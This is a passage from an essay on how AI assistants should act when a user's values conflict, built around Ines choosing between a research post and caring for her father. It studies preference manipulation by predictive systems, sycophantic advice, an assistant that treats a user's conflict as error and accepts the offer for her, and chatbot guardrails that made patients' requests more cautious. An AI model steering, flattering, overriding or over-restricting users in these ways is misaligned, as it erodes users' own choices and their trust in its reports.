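The agent can then either pick at random or refer the choice to a person, an approach called keeping a human in the loop. Wang argues that involving a person often doesn't solve the problem. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous, and speed causes similar problems in automated trading, medicine and warfare. People also build many agents so that they no longer have to make certain decisions. They have long let ordinary software choose for them without requiring it to recognise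 hard choices.

Wang therefore thinks the problem deserves most attention where decisions are neither frequent nor urgent. Ines's decision about the post is neither, so the objection doesn't apply to asking her about it, though it does count against asking her about everything else the assistant does in a week.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

Anthropic released a new constitution for its general assistant, Claude, on 21 January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses its principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training. Anthropic says it wants models to apply broad principles with judgment and reserves firm rules for some high-stakes behaviour. The relevant principle for Ines is autonomy, which *Glossary*, an unofficial guide to the constitution, defines as respecting people's right "to make their own informed decisions" about their own lives.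 Under the constitution, Claude should also offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, whose February 2025 edition prohibited an assistant from ever steering the user in pursuit of its own agenda, and gave selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as examples of steering.

Both documents leave the decision to Ines. But the assistant could respect her right to decide by giving her either a bare list of options or a frank recommendation, so that right doesn't determine which it should give. A rule against pursuing an agenda also doesn't cover an assistant that has no agenda but still influences her by what it puts first.

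### Whether a presentation can be neutral

The assistant has to decide which options to list before Ines can choose among them. The numbers from her earlier choice show how much the list depends on the method. "Going" is a single option until the assistant asks the university about monthly visits, after which there are two versions of it.

| How the assistant selects options | Before asking about visits | After asking about visits |
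|---|---|---|
| Levi's rule | Stay, go | Stay, go with visits, go without |
| Sen's rule | Stay, go, half-time post | Stay, go with visits, go without |
| Pareto optimisation | Stay, go, half-time post | Stay, go with visits, go without, half-time post |

Whether Ines sees the half-time post depends on a dispute in decision theory that she has probably never heard of. Splitting "going" into two options also changes the list. If she were tired and picked at random from the options Levi's rule allows, her chance of leaving would be one half before the split and two-thirds after it.

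Order matters as well, because which life Ines learns about first could change which one she favours. An assistant could choose the order at random, which would prevent a consistent bias across many users, but Ines would still have to read one description before the other.

Even labelling a choice as hard or easy influences the person making it. Telling Ines that her choice is hard may make her doubt a view she already held, and telling her that it is easy may stop her from thinking further. The Oxford project's app would go beyond labelling when it elicits possible commitments, since a person given three to consider may not think of a fourth.

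A subtler influence comes from training systems to predict what people want. Villiger reports the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's observation that a system can become more accurate by changing people's preferences to fit its predictions. A film service can keep recommending the same kind of film until the viewer likes it, because people tend to grow fond of what they see repeatedly. If Ines's assistant predicted that she would go and began sending her listings for flats to rent near the university, the listings might make the prediction come true.

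The assistant therefore can't be neutral, but it can make its influence easier for Ines to notice and correct. It can say which options it left out and why, describe in her own words what she would give up with each choice, and ask whether anything is missing. This is better than an unexplained list, but it makes the message longer, and a tired reader may skip the explanation.

### When asking is costly or unwelcome

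Suppose the assistant makes 200 small decisions a week for Ines, and one in ten involves values she has never ranked. If each question took two minutes, she would spend 40 minutes a week answering. Chang accepts that her approach may be too slow for some uses. She thinks this is partly appropriate, because AI is less suitable for a field full of hard choices. She also suggests that systems might skip hard cases that make little difference to the outcome.

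The assistant can find such cases by estimating the most Ines could lose under any weighting she finds reasonable. In the choice about the post, staying can score up to 3.4 points below the best option, and going up to 3.1 points below. If two trains home, one faster and one quieter, never differ by more than 0.1 points, the assistant can book either. To do this, it has to score large and small decisions on the same scale, which is difficult, but a rough scale is enough to distinguish choices as different as these. Ines could also adopt a policy of the kind Bratman describes, for example that her father's hospital appointments take priority over meetings. The assistant could then apply it without asking.

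Asking about important decisions can be unwelcome too. After a month, Ines might write, "I can't think about this any more. Please just decide." If the AI repeated the options, it would respect her right to choose between staying and going, but not her decision to stop choosing, which is also a decision about her own life.

On Chang's view, the assistant can't commit for Ines, but she needn't commit at all, because drifting is permissible. Villiger says that AI can serve as a coin toss for someone who wants to be told what to do. But a language model is a poor substitute for a coin if it favors the same option every time, as the models the Ash Center describes do. Everyone who asked a similar question might get the same answer and think it impartial. If Ines wants chance to decide, the assistant should run a real random draw and tell her that it did.

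Ines may want advice instead. Villiger warns against committing to an option merely because a chatbot recommended it, since the person would then have no reason of her own. But he thinks a conversation can help her find one, or she can recognise a reason in the model's text and adopt it. His example is someone choosing between medicine and philosophy who realises, while talking it over, that she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others' wellbeing. So the assistant could recommend that Ines go, and explain that her values support staying equally well, that it chose to give extra weight to her years of preparation, and that she might weigh them differently.

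## An AI that preserves the conflict or acts on a default

Asking Ines only works if she answers. She might be ill, out of phone range or too tired of the question to reply when something has to happen. Her assistant can prepare by keeping an accurate record of her conflict, so that it doesn't act on a preference she never had. It can also have a default action for when she makes no choice.

### How forced comparisons erase a conflict

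Developers often teach a language model what people want by having it write two answers to the same request and asking a person which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The person usually has to pick one answer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this leaves people no way to report that they can't rank the two.

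They model a person with competing values as having a separate score for each value. When she has to choose, she combines the scores using a weight, but the weight isn't fixed in her mind and comes out slightly differently each time. Suppose option x is better than option y by *a* on the first value and by *b* on the second, where either number can be negative. The probability that she picks x is then approximately

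Φ( (*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*) / (τ |*a* − *b*|) )

Here *t* is her average weight on the first value, τ is how much that weight varies, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve) is at most x.

On Ines's scores, staying is 7 points better than going for care and 6 points worse for work. If her weight on care averages 0.45 and τ is 0.1, the formula gives Φ(−0.15/1.3), so she would choose to stay about 45 per cent of the time. But she would choose the post with an extra £5,000 of funding over the same post without it practically every time, because her values don't conflict there and the post without the money isn't better under any weight.

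Asking Ines about many pairs of options many times could distinguish this pattern from carelessness, since a careless person would also waver over small sums of money. But nobody decides on the same job offer fifty times. If Ines answers once and says "go", the data will show only a preference for going.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person who answers like this looks error-prone to a machine that assumes she has a single score for each option. In the game they study, a machine tries to get a person the best outcome by her own scores, and it can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or let her decide. If it is certain of her scores and expects her to make mistakes, letting her decide is never its best move. Such an assistant would score going at 5.85 and staying at 5.7, the totals at a weight of 0.45. It would treat Ines's conflict as error and expect her to choose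 wrongly 45 per cent of the time. Letting her decide would then be worth only about 5.78, so it would accept the post without asking her.

Their solution is to let people say that neither option beats the other, and to learn several scores for each option instead of one. In a simulation with 100 choices among 60 options, their method recovered two hidden sets of scores well enough to reproduce the choices. They prove that when conflicts are recorded this way and the person is rational, neither of the machine's other moves beats letting her decide.

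If the person makes mistakes, the proof favors letting her decide only when the machine is uncertain about what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish a person with competing values from one who can't tell two similar options apart, but both would say "I can't choose," and some people would probably say it to save effort. The evidence so far is mathematical proof and simulation, so it doesn't show that a language model trained on such answers would handle hard choices better.

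### What an accurate record leaves undecided

An assistant with an accurate record would know that neither staying nor going beats the other, but it would still have to do something about the offer. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a machine that can't rank its options takes no action, and a person who can't rank a proposal against the status quo keeps the status quo, which for Ines would mean staying.

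Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes this a general objection. Spizzirri calls it a "real improvement" to keep a set of options that nothing else beats, rather than forcing everything onto one scale, but argues that it only postpones the problem until the system acts. The system then has to choose from the set in one of three ways, each with a cost:

- A hidden weighting brings back the single scale.
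- An arbitrary choice gives up the claim to be acting on anyone's values.
- Asking a person every time is impractical for a system that makes many decisions, such as one that moderates online posts and has to balance free expression against safety.

The objection is strongest for systems like the moderator and weaker for Ines's assistant, because a job offer is rare enough that the assistant can ask her about it. If there is no fact about whether she should stay or go, an arbitrary choice between the two doesn't depart from her values, and both Levi's and Williams's rules permit it. Spizzirri also argues that asking people doesn't solve the problem, because a person's choice is only a fact about what she did, and facts alone can't establish what someone ought to do. A Humean constructivist has less reason to worry about this, since on that view Ines's reasons depend on facts about what she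 values.

The three ways of choosing also leave out cases where the system can do something that is good on every resolution of the person's values. In those cases, it doesn't need to weigh the resolutions against each other.

Spizzirri's other main claim is that any fixed description of values fails once people stop updating it. This also applies to a record of a conflict. If Ines's father agrees in June to move abroad with her, an assistant relying on a record from March would protect a choice she no longer faces.

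### An offer that lapses on Friday

Suppose the university's offer expires on Friday, and Ines is walking in the mountains without phone signal until Sunday. Her assistant can ask the university for an extension, accept on condition that she can withdraw, or do nothing.

Doing nothing means that the offer lapses and she stays, even though it may seem to respect her indecision. If the university's letter had treated silence as acceptance, doing nothing would have committed her to going. So the result of doing nothing depends on how the university worded its letter, not on her values.

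Medicine has similar cases. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation* surveyed people on long-term dialysis about the care they would want if they became seriously ill. The most common answer was care focused on comfort, but most of them hadn't documented their wishes. Most of those who died during the study received relatively intensive treatment, whatever they had said they valued. Hospitals tend to provide intensive treatment when there are no instructions, so nobody had to choose it for these patients.

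Acting still differs from not acting. If the assistant accepts, it makes a commitment in Ines's name, and the university may turn away another candidate as a result. This is a good reason for caution, especially if she never said that it could make commitments of this size. But if she has authorised it to answer the university, it is responsible for letting the offer lapse, much as a solicitor is responsible for missing a filing deadline.

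Suppose that withdrawing an acceptance would lower Ines's score by half a point, for embarrassment and lost goodwill, and that once she is back she does whatever suits her best. The table uses the scores from her earlier choice to show what is at stake at the two ends of the range of weights she finds reasonable.

| What the assistant does | Total if care has a weight of 0.2 | Total if care has a weight of 0.7 | Most she could lose |
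|---|---|---|---|
| Gets an extension | 7.6 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Accepts, with a right to withdraw | 7.6 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Accepts with no way out | 7.6 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Does nothing | 4.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 |

### What every resolution approves

One possible default is for the assistant to do only what every coherent resolution of the person's values supports, which applies the cautious reading to its own conduct. Asking for an extension passes this test. On resolutions that favour the post, asking is much better than letting the offer lapse, even if it slightly annoys the university. On resolutions that favour her father, asking does no harm, because she can still turn the post down and the university's annoyance would not matter.

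Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, made an early proposal of this kind, for a powerful AI acting for all of humanity, in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he wrongly believes it contains a diamond, and someone who knows the diamond is in box B doesn't help him by handing over box A. Yudkowsky's AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would follow those wishes where "our wishes cohere rather than interfere", a phrase from the essay quoted in *Coherent extrapolated volition* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

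LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's clarification that, despite the word "coherent", idealised wishes need not agree, even for one person, and that the AI should act only on the parts that do. If a person's wishes could settle in several different ways, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself", where "satisficing" means good enough but not necessarily the best.

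Ines fits this description. Her wishes would differ depending on whether she learned about nursing or the laboratory first, but either way she would want the offer to stay open until she returned. An AI following Yudkowsky's rule would therefore ask for the extension.

If the university refuses, though, one of the avenues closes on Friday whatever the assistant does. Under the rule, the AI should not decide, but by then every available act favours one of her resolutions over the other. Accepting with a right to withdraw comes close to satisfying both resolutions, since she would lose at most half a point, but someone would have to judge that this is close enough.

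LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports other problems with the proposal. Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it confused a way of starting an AI off with a description of a good world to live in. The entry also mentions that such a system would be hard to build and that human values may not converge. None of these problems counts against the narrower rule of acting where a person's own resolutions agree, which requires only a fairly good idea of what they are.

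### What is easiest to reverse

The assistant could instead do whatever Ines can most easily undo. This favours accepting with a right to withdraw, because she can back out after accepting but probably can't recover an offer that has lapsed. Unlike the previous default, this one nearly always gives an answer, since one option is usually the easiest to undo.

Leaving things as they are is the irreversible course here, contrary to what people often assume, because she would miss the deadline for accepting the post. Which act is reversible can also change over time. If she accepts the post on Friday, she can easily withdraw on Sunday. But if she moves abroad and her father dies that winter, she can't get back the months she would have spent with him. So this default justifies accepting the post, but not moving abroad.

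The rule doesn't account for effects on other people unless the assistant counts them separately. Ines can withdraw on Sunday, but a candidate the university rejected on Saturday may have taken another job by then. So the assistant should tell the university that Ines hasn't decided, even if the university then refuses a provisional acceptance.

People may also rarely reverse a decision even when they easily could. Ines might come back to find a warm email from her new head of department and feel that withdrawing would be rude. If people usually keep whatever the default gave them, a reversible default still strongly influences what they end up with. The evidence from hospitals discussed below suggests that many people do keep the default.

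### What most people would want

The assistant could also do what most people in Ines's position would choose. This is reasonable when nothing is known about a person. Doctors treating an unconscious stranger reasonably assume that she wants what most patients want. A default based on the majority also means that fewer people have to change it.

What most people would choose is a poor guide for Ines. Suppose a survey found that seventy per cent of people would stay with a parent. If her assistant knew nothing about her, this would be some evidence of what she wanted. But it has learned from years of her messages that she is torn, so she has no settled preference for the survey to be evidence of. On Humean constructivism, other people's values aren't a source of reasons for her either, just as her brother's weren't.

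A majority default can still be fairer than the alternative when an institution has to set one rule for thousands of people, as hospitals do. But it has to reflect the right majority, which is hard to identify if people's answers depend on how they are asked.

### The advance-directive experiment

In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) tested how far a default could influence what people choose in an advance directive, a form stating what treatment they want if they later can't speak for themselves. They recruited 132 outpatients in Philadelphia who were at least fifty, had incurable chest diseases such as lung cancer, and hadn't already completed a directive. The forms were legally valid, and the patients had a direct interest in what they wrote.

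Each patient received one of three versions at random. All three offered the same options, including the goals of relieving pain and suffering and of extending life. One version had an X already beside the comfort goal, another had it beside the life-extension goal, and the standard version had nothing marked. Patients could reject a marked option by crossing it out and initialling another. The consent form stated that versions were assigned by chance.

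Among the 94 patients whose completed forms the researchers analysed, 77 per cent chose comfort when it was the default and 61 per cent when there was no default. When life extension was the default, 43 per cent crossed it out and chose comfort. Defaults also affected choices about specific treatments. For example, 54 per cent declined a feeding tube when comfort was the default, compared with 26 per cent when life extension was.

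An investigator then telephoned the patients, explained the defaults and how their own form differed from the others, read back their choices and asked if they wanted to change anything. Only two of the 95 who had returned forms wanted to reconsider. One changed only the person he had named to make decisions for him, and the other never sent back a new form. Two months later, the groups were equally satisfied with their planning, with average scores above 4.5 out of 5.

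If every patient had held a firm view, the three versions would have produced roughly the same results. We can roughly estimate how many didn't by assuming that marking an option never puts anyone off it. On that assumption, about two-thirds of patients had a view that withstood the default, since 43 per cent would have chosen comfort on any version and 23 per cent wouldn't have chosen it on any. The choice of the remaining 34 per cent depended on the form: 18 per cent would have chosen comfort unless life extension was marked, and 16 per cent would have chosen it only if comfort was marked.

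Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients lack deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care. They suggest that people form preferences on the spot when a choice is rare and they have little chance to learn from the result.

### What missing preferences don't establish

A patient may follow the default even if his values don't leave the question open. He may have firm values, such as not wanting to burden his daughter, but never have worked out what they imply about ventilators. In that case there is an answer he doesn't know. He may also think the two goals are equally good, so that they are tied and he can reasonably accept either. Or he may have taken the X for a doctor's recommendation, despite what the consent form said. The experiment compared groups of patients, not the same patient under different forms, so it can't separate these explanations.

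The telephone calls don't distinguish between them either. People might keep their choice because they don't mind which goal they have, because they don't want to discuss their own deaths again, or because they have come to prefer what they signed.

One could test whether patients have hidden preferences by asking them to think harder. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, a randomised trial with seriously ill hospital patients, did this for four imagined situations. Patients encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices as patients who had to answer intuitively. So a little reflection doesn't seem to uncover preferences that quick answers miss. But the result would look the same if most patients already knew what they wanted, or needed months of thought rather than minutes.

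The 2013 experiment was also small, and fewer than half of the eligible patients agreed to take part. Halpern said that it didn't yet show whether doctors should use defaults in practice, according to Medical Xpress' *'Default' options influence patient choices in advance care directives, study shows* (2013). But he and his co-authors point out that the standard form has a default of its own. If patients leave it blank and later can't speak for themselves, relatives and doctors decide for them, and hospitals tend to extend life unless somebody asks them not to. Most patients whose form had no option marked in advance chose comfort, so the researchers suspect that the existing default serves many people badly.

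### Later trials

*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (Halpern, Small and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 515 patients at 20 clinics in Pennsylvania, and the defaults again changed what patients chose. The table gives the percentage choosing comfort in both trials. The rows for all patients count everyone who didn't return a form as not choosing comfort, which makes the effect look smaller.

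| Trial and patients counted | Comfort marked | Nothing marked | Life extension marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, completed forms | 77 | 61 | 43 |
| 2013, all patients | 50 | 47 | 31 |
| 2020, completed forms | 63.5 | 49.5 | 37.5 |
| 2020, all patients | 33.9 | 28.5 | 22.0 |

The larger trial also followed the patients for a median of 18 months. Neither default reduced the days they spent out of hospital, and the researchers found no differences in quality of life, place of death or the cost of hospital care. The defaults changed what patients wrote, but the trial found no evidence that they changed the care patients received. Ines's assistant can't count on its default making so little difference, because an acceptance takes effect as soon as the university reads it.

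*Structuring healthcare advance directives* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar study of 179 patients with advanced cancer at a hospital in Shandong, China. When comfort was marked, 32.6 per cent chose it, compared with 16.3 per cent when it was only listed first. For life extension, the figures were 66 and 37.2 per cent. Ye, Ma and colleagues conclude that these patients had no deep-seated preferences either.

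Their results are less clear than the American ones. Among patients whose form had nothing marked, 58.1 per cent chose life extension when comfort was listed first, but only 37.2 per cent did when life extension was listed first. This 21-point gap is the opposite of what one would expect and suggests that chance had a large influence in groups of about 43 people. Marking life extension added only 8 points compared with the 58.1 per cent. The patients also knew that their answers wouldn't affect their treatment, so they had less reason to think hard about them.

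The study does show how much a majority default depends on whose choices it is based on. With no option marked and comfort listed first, most of the Philadelphia patients chose comfort, while most of the Shandong patients chose life extension. If a company used American data to set one default for its assistant everywhere, it would give many Chinese patients the opposite of what people around them choose.

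Other people also seem to regard a choice made under a default as weaker evidence of what a person wants. A conference poster, *Choices Influenced by Defaults Are More Likely to be Overridden* (Cloughesy, 2023), reports that people were more willing to override a patient's preferences if the patient had stated them on a form with a default. That seems sensible, at least for the roughly one-third of patients who would have accepted either goal.

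Ines's assistant should be just as careful with its own records. If it accepts the post on Friday and she lets the acceptance stand, it shouldn't treat this as proof that she prefers research to caring for her father, because the assistant made the choice and she may only have gone along with it. An assistant that learned from its own defaults would soon fill its records with preferences she had never formed, just as if it had forced her to answer every comparison.

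## An AI that lets the person's later choice settle the question

Suppose the assistant accepted the post provisionally on Friday. On Sunday evening Ines reads its message, thinks for an hour and replies that she is going. The assistant can now confirm the acceptance, but it also has to decide what to record about her, since it will have to handle other conflicts between her father and her work. Her reply is consistent with three claims about her.

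Her choice may reveal that the research mattered more to her all along, in which case her question had an answer that she had trouble seeing. It may create a ranking that she didn't have on Saturday, as Chang thinks a commitment does. Or it may only end the question by giving the university the reply it needed, while both things matter to her exactly as before.

| If her choice | Was there an answer on Saturday? | What the assistant should do in the next similar conflict |
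|---|---|---|
| Reveals a value | Yes | Favour her work, and reread her old messages in that light |
| Creates a value | No | Favour her work from now on |
| Only ends the question | No | Treat the conflict as unresolved and ask her |

The first claim, that Ines's choice reveals what she valued all along, is incompatible with indeterminacy because it implies that her conflict never had two equally good resolutions. The assistant can't assume that it did or that it didn't, so it needs evidence.

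### Why later approval is weak evidence

If the assistant waits and finds that Ines is glad she went, it can't tell from that which life her earlier values favoured. Either life would shape what she cares about, so she would probably have been glad to have stayed, too.

Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the research mattered more to her and that it didn't. Suppose also that she has a 90 per cent chance of being glad she went if the research mattered more, and an 80 per cent chance if it didn't. Learning that she is glad then raises the assistant's confidence that the research mattered more from 50 to only 53 per cent. Regret would be more informative, lowering it to 33 per cent.

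Asking other people has a similar weakness. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others tell her. Harman then considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they think of how glad they are that their children exist. Someone can reasonably be glad of a particular child, or of friends she made abroad, even if her choice wasn't the better one. Had she chosen differently, she would never have known what she was missing.

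The problem is worse when somebody else makes the decision. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, argues that "you'll be glad I did it" has limits as a justification for choices that may change who the other person becomes. If the assistant had irrevocably accepted the post and Ines thanked it years later, its decision would have helped shape the person thanking it.

### Free-choice experiments

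Psychologists have studied how small choices affect what people like. In 1956 Jack Brehm had people rate a set of items, choose between two of them and rate the set again. Ratings of the chosen item tended to rise and ratings of the rejected one to fall. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people relieve the discomfort of having passed up something attractive by deciding that it wasn't so attractive. Dozens of later experiments found the same pattern, and psychologists took it as proof that choices create preferences.

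Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose someone ranks fifteen flavours of ice cream and puts Rocky Road seventh and Chocolate Chip ninth. Rankings like this are always a little imprecise. If she then chooses Chocolate Chip over Rocky Road, she probably liked it more than her ranking suggested, so it should rise when she ranks the flavours again.

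In a test of this, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints. Half then chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all fifteen again. The other half ranked the prints twice before making that choice. In the first group, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average between the two rankings. In the second group they moved apart by 1.75 places, although these students hadn't yet chosen and didn't know that they would. So about four-fifths of the movement in the first group can't have been an effect of choosing.

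The remaining difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that choosing has no effect. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true difference between about −0.9 and +1.8 places. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem accompanying the experiment is incorrect as stated, although a version holds in a particular case. The experiment doesn't depend on the theorem.

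Later studies were designed to avoid the problem. Some used Chen and Risen's second group as a control. Others made the choice uninformative, for example by telling people that they had chosen subliminally when a computer had picked at random. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that unpublished studies with no effect explained it. If two groups differed by that much, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower one about 61 per cent of the time.

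The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) criticize most of these studies for using hypothetical choices, self-reported liking and deception, so they ran an experiment with real money and no deception. Each participant made eight choices between a target lottery and another that was plainly better or plainly worse, which let the researchers decide at random whether people would choose the target or reject it. Participants then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Among the 586 people who had always taken the plainly better lottery, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them.

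These results are compatible if choosing shapes preferences mainly when people cannot compare the options precisely. The lotteries had exact prizes and probabilities, and the first round of choices involved no sacrifice. Ines's options are more like the art prints, which are harder to compare precisely. The free-choice studies therefore give modest support to the claim that choices create preferences, and Chen and Risen's control group shows that choices also reveal preferences that a first ranking measured badly. But liking a print slightly more a few minutes later is very different from judging that one's work should come before one's father.

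### Choice blindness

If Ines's choice revealed a value she already had, she should be able to explain it. But experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that somebody has swapped their choice for another, suggest that the assistant shouldn't treat a good explanation as proof that she already had the value.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles and others rated positions on current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism. The experimenters then asked them to turn back to the first page, read some answers aloud and explain them. By then a paper slip had come off the page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, leaving two of the statements reversed.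 Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should forbid such monitoring now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should permit it.

Participants noticed a little under half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one, and three independent raters judged that 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their original answer was strong, but they still missed nearly a third of reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

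Hall and colleagues consider using the swap as an "acid test" in which an attitude counts as real only if the person notices its reversal. They hesitate to accept this test because it would imply that half the Swedish population had no articulated attitudes about the most visible moral questions of the day. They also speculate that the reversed views might have lasted if nobody had explained the swap.

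A later study in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), gives some reason to doubt that. It found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident about swapped answers than about genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the swap, so some trace of the original view seems to survive.

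How often people notice also depends on how the swap happens. *Depolarizing American voters* reports two American experiments, in which participants corrected 12 per cent and 41 per cent of the false answers. The lower figure came from a paper survey whose answers were changed by sleight of hand. People may have thought an answer in their own writing must be theirs, whereas they know that computers malfunction.

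In choice blindness experiments, many participants gave sincere reasons for views they had rejected minutes earlier. This suggests that people who explain a choice afterward aren't always discovering what they already valued, but it doesn't show that choices create lasting values. The immediate danger for the assistant is that its own record of what a person said may be inaccurate. If it tells Ines, "In March you said your work came first," when she said nothing so definite, she may accept the summary and begin to defend it.

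### Levitt's coin toss

The closest experiment to Ines's case involved real decisions. In 2013 the economist Steven Levitt set up a website for people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job, ending a relationship or having a child. After answering some questions, they tossed a virtual coin, with one side for making the change and the other for leaving things as they were. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) analyses 22,511 tosses, with follow-up surveys after two and six months.

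Two months later, people whose coin toss came up in favor of change were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than the rest. The gap was 11 points for decisions that outside raters considered important.

Because the coin toss was random, Levitt could estimate how changing affected the people the coin swayed. He divided the difference in average happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share who had changed. For important decisions, changing raised happiness by about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale after six months, with a standard error of 0.65. The effect after two months was smaller and not statistically significant. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes.

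These estimates are rough. The gain of 2.2 points comes from a difference of only about a quarter of a point between the heads and tails groups, and the estimate for quitting a job, 5.2 points, is hard to believe. Participants tended to be young, male and well educated, and many were fans of Levitt's books and podcasts. Only 8,159 six-month surveys came back, partly because the study ended before some people were due to receive one.

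After two months, Levitt asked people whether they would make the same decision again, and scored "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and anything else as 0.5. For important decisions the average was 0.89. People who had changed scored only about 0.03 higher than people who hadn't, after adjusting for their other characteristics. Although changing raised the score by an estimated 0.29 among people whom the coin had swayed, most participants approved of whatever they had done, so an assistant learns little from hearing "I'd do it again."

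The study mainly supports the claim that a choice can end a question without revealing a value. A coin toss doesn't depend on anybody's values, yet it settled questions that people had failed to settle themselves, and many were content with the result. If Levitt is right about caution, some participants' questions also had an answer, which they missed because they were wrong about what would make them happy. Ines could be making the same mistake about going abroad. But her question isn't only about her own happiness, and an average over thousands of people doesn't show how much her father's care should count.

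### When an AI helped to produce the choice

So far the assistant has only observed Ines's choice. In practice it will often have discussed the choice with her first, and the evidence on how much such discussions change people's minds is mixed.

*Tailored to you* (2026) reviews several studies of personal advice. In one, by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In another, language models gave more sycophantic advice than crowds of people did, more often telling people what they wanted to hear. But people don't follow AI advice blindly. When Landes and colleagues (2026) varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, few adopted the badly justified advice.

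Reports of following advice may overstate its influence, because someone who was already planning to change jobs can truthfully say that she followed advice to do so. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a stricter test. Its 572 participants included advisers and deciders, who had a chance of winning £97 and chose how to split it between themselves and a malaria charity. Some of the deciders discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how they split the money.

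That is somewhat reassuring, but with about 150 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. The people who received advice had also stated a preference before the conversation, which may have made them more likely to stick to it. And most people have some idea of how much they want to give to charity, whereas Ines has looked for a view and found none.

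Longer use may matter more than a single conversation. In the randomised trial reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Emotional support made up 43.1 per cent of the conversations about personal topics and 9.6 per cent of the open-ended ones. Before and after the trial, the researchers asked people whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They found that emotional support shifted these preferences even in people who hadn't chosen it. An assistant could therefore change how Ines decides without arguing for either option, for instance if she began to consult it instead of her brother.

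In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a chatbot influenced doctors through their patients. Researchers gave randomly selected patients access to the chatbot, which changed what they knew and what they asked their doctors for. The effects were concentrated among the doctors whose decisions the chatbot had the most room to change. Patients with access were less satisfied with their consultations and less inclined to follow medical advice, though several of these survey estimates were imprecise. The researchers attribute the direction of the changes to defensive guardrails from the AI's training. Each patient presumably felt that her request was her own, but many patients' requests had shifted in the same direction because a single developer had trained the chatbot to be cautious.

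None of these studies followed people torn between two things that mattered equally to them, so we shouldn't infer from the charity experiment that an assistant can't sway Ines, or from the medical one that it surely will.

Influence does the most damage when a choice is supposed to reveal what the person already values. Suppose that Ines, left to herself, would say "go" 80 per cent of the time if the research mattered more to her and 40 per cent of the time if it didn't. An assistant that heard "go" could raise its confidence that the research mattered more from 50 to 67 per cent. If months of flat listings and cheerful emails about the laboratory had raised those chances to 95 and 80 per cent, "go" would raise its confidence only to 54 per cent. Sycophancy has a similar effect. If Ines mentions the laboratory first and the assistant responds with enthusiasm, her final choice may only reflect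 the order in which she brought things up.

A value that Ines acquires with an assistant's help may still be her own. People acquire values from friends, teachers and novels, and on Humean constructivism a new judgment gives her reasons if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other values, whatever caused it. But then a persistent assistant could change her standpoint so thoroughly that its recommendation became correct, and the constructivist couldn't say that she was mistaken. The objection has to concern what the assistant did, judged by the values she had beforehand, which may well include not wanting software to change them. An assistant that pushed her towards one life and then cited her approval would be relying on evidence it had produced itself.

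If her choice only ended the question, the assistant shouldn't infer anything about her values from it, so the influence didn't distort what the assistant knows about them. But the influence may still have kept her from making the decision herself.

### Tests before treating a choice as settled

An assistant should normally carry out Ines's choice whether or not the choice reveals or creates a value, because she is entitled to choose without proving that her values favour the result. The assistant needs stronger evidence before it changes its record of what she values or uses the choice to decide something else for her.

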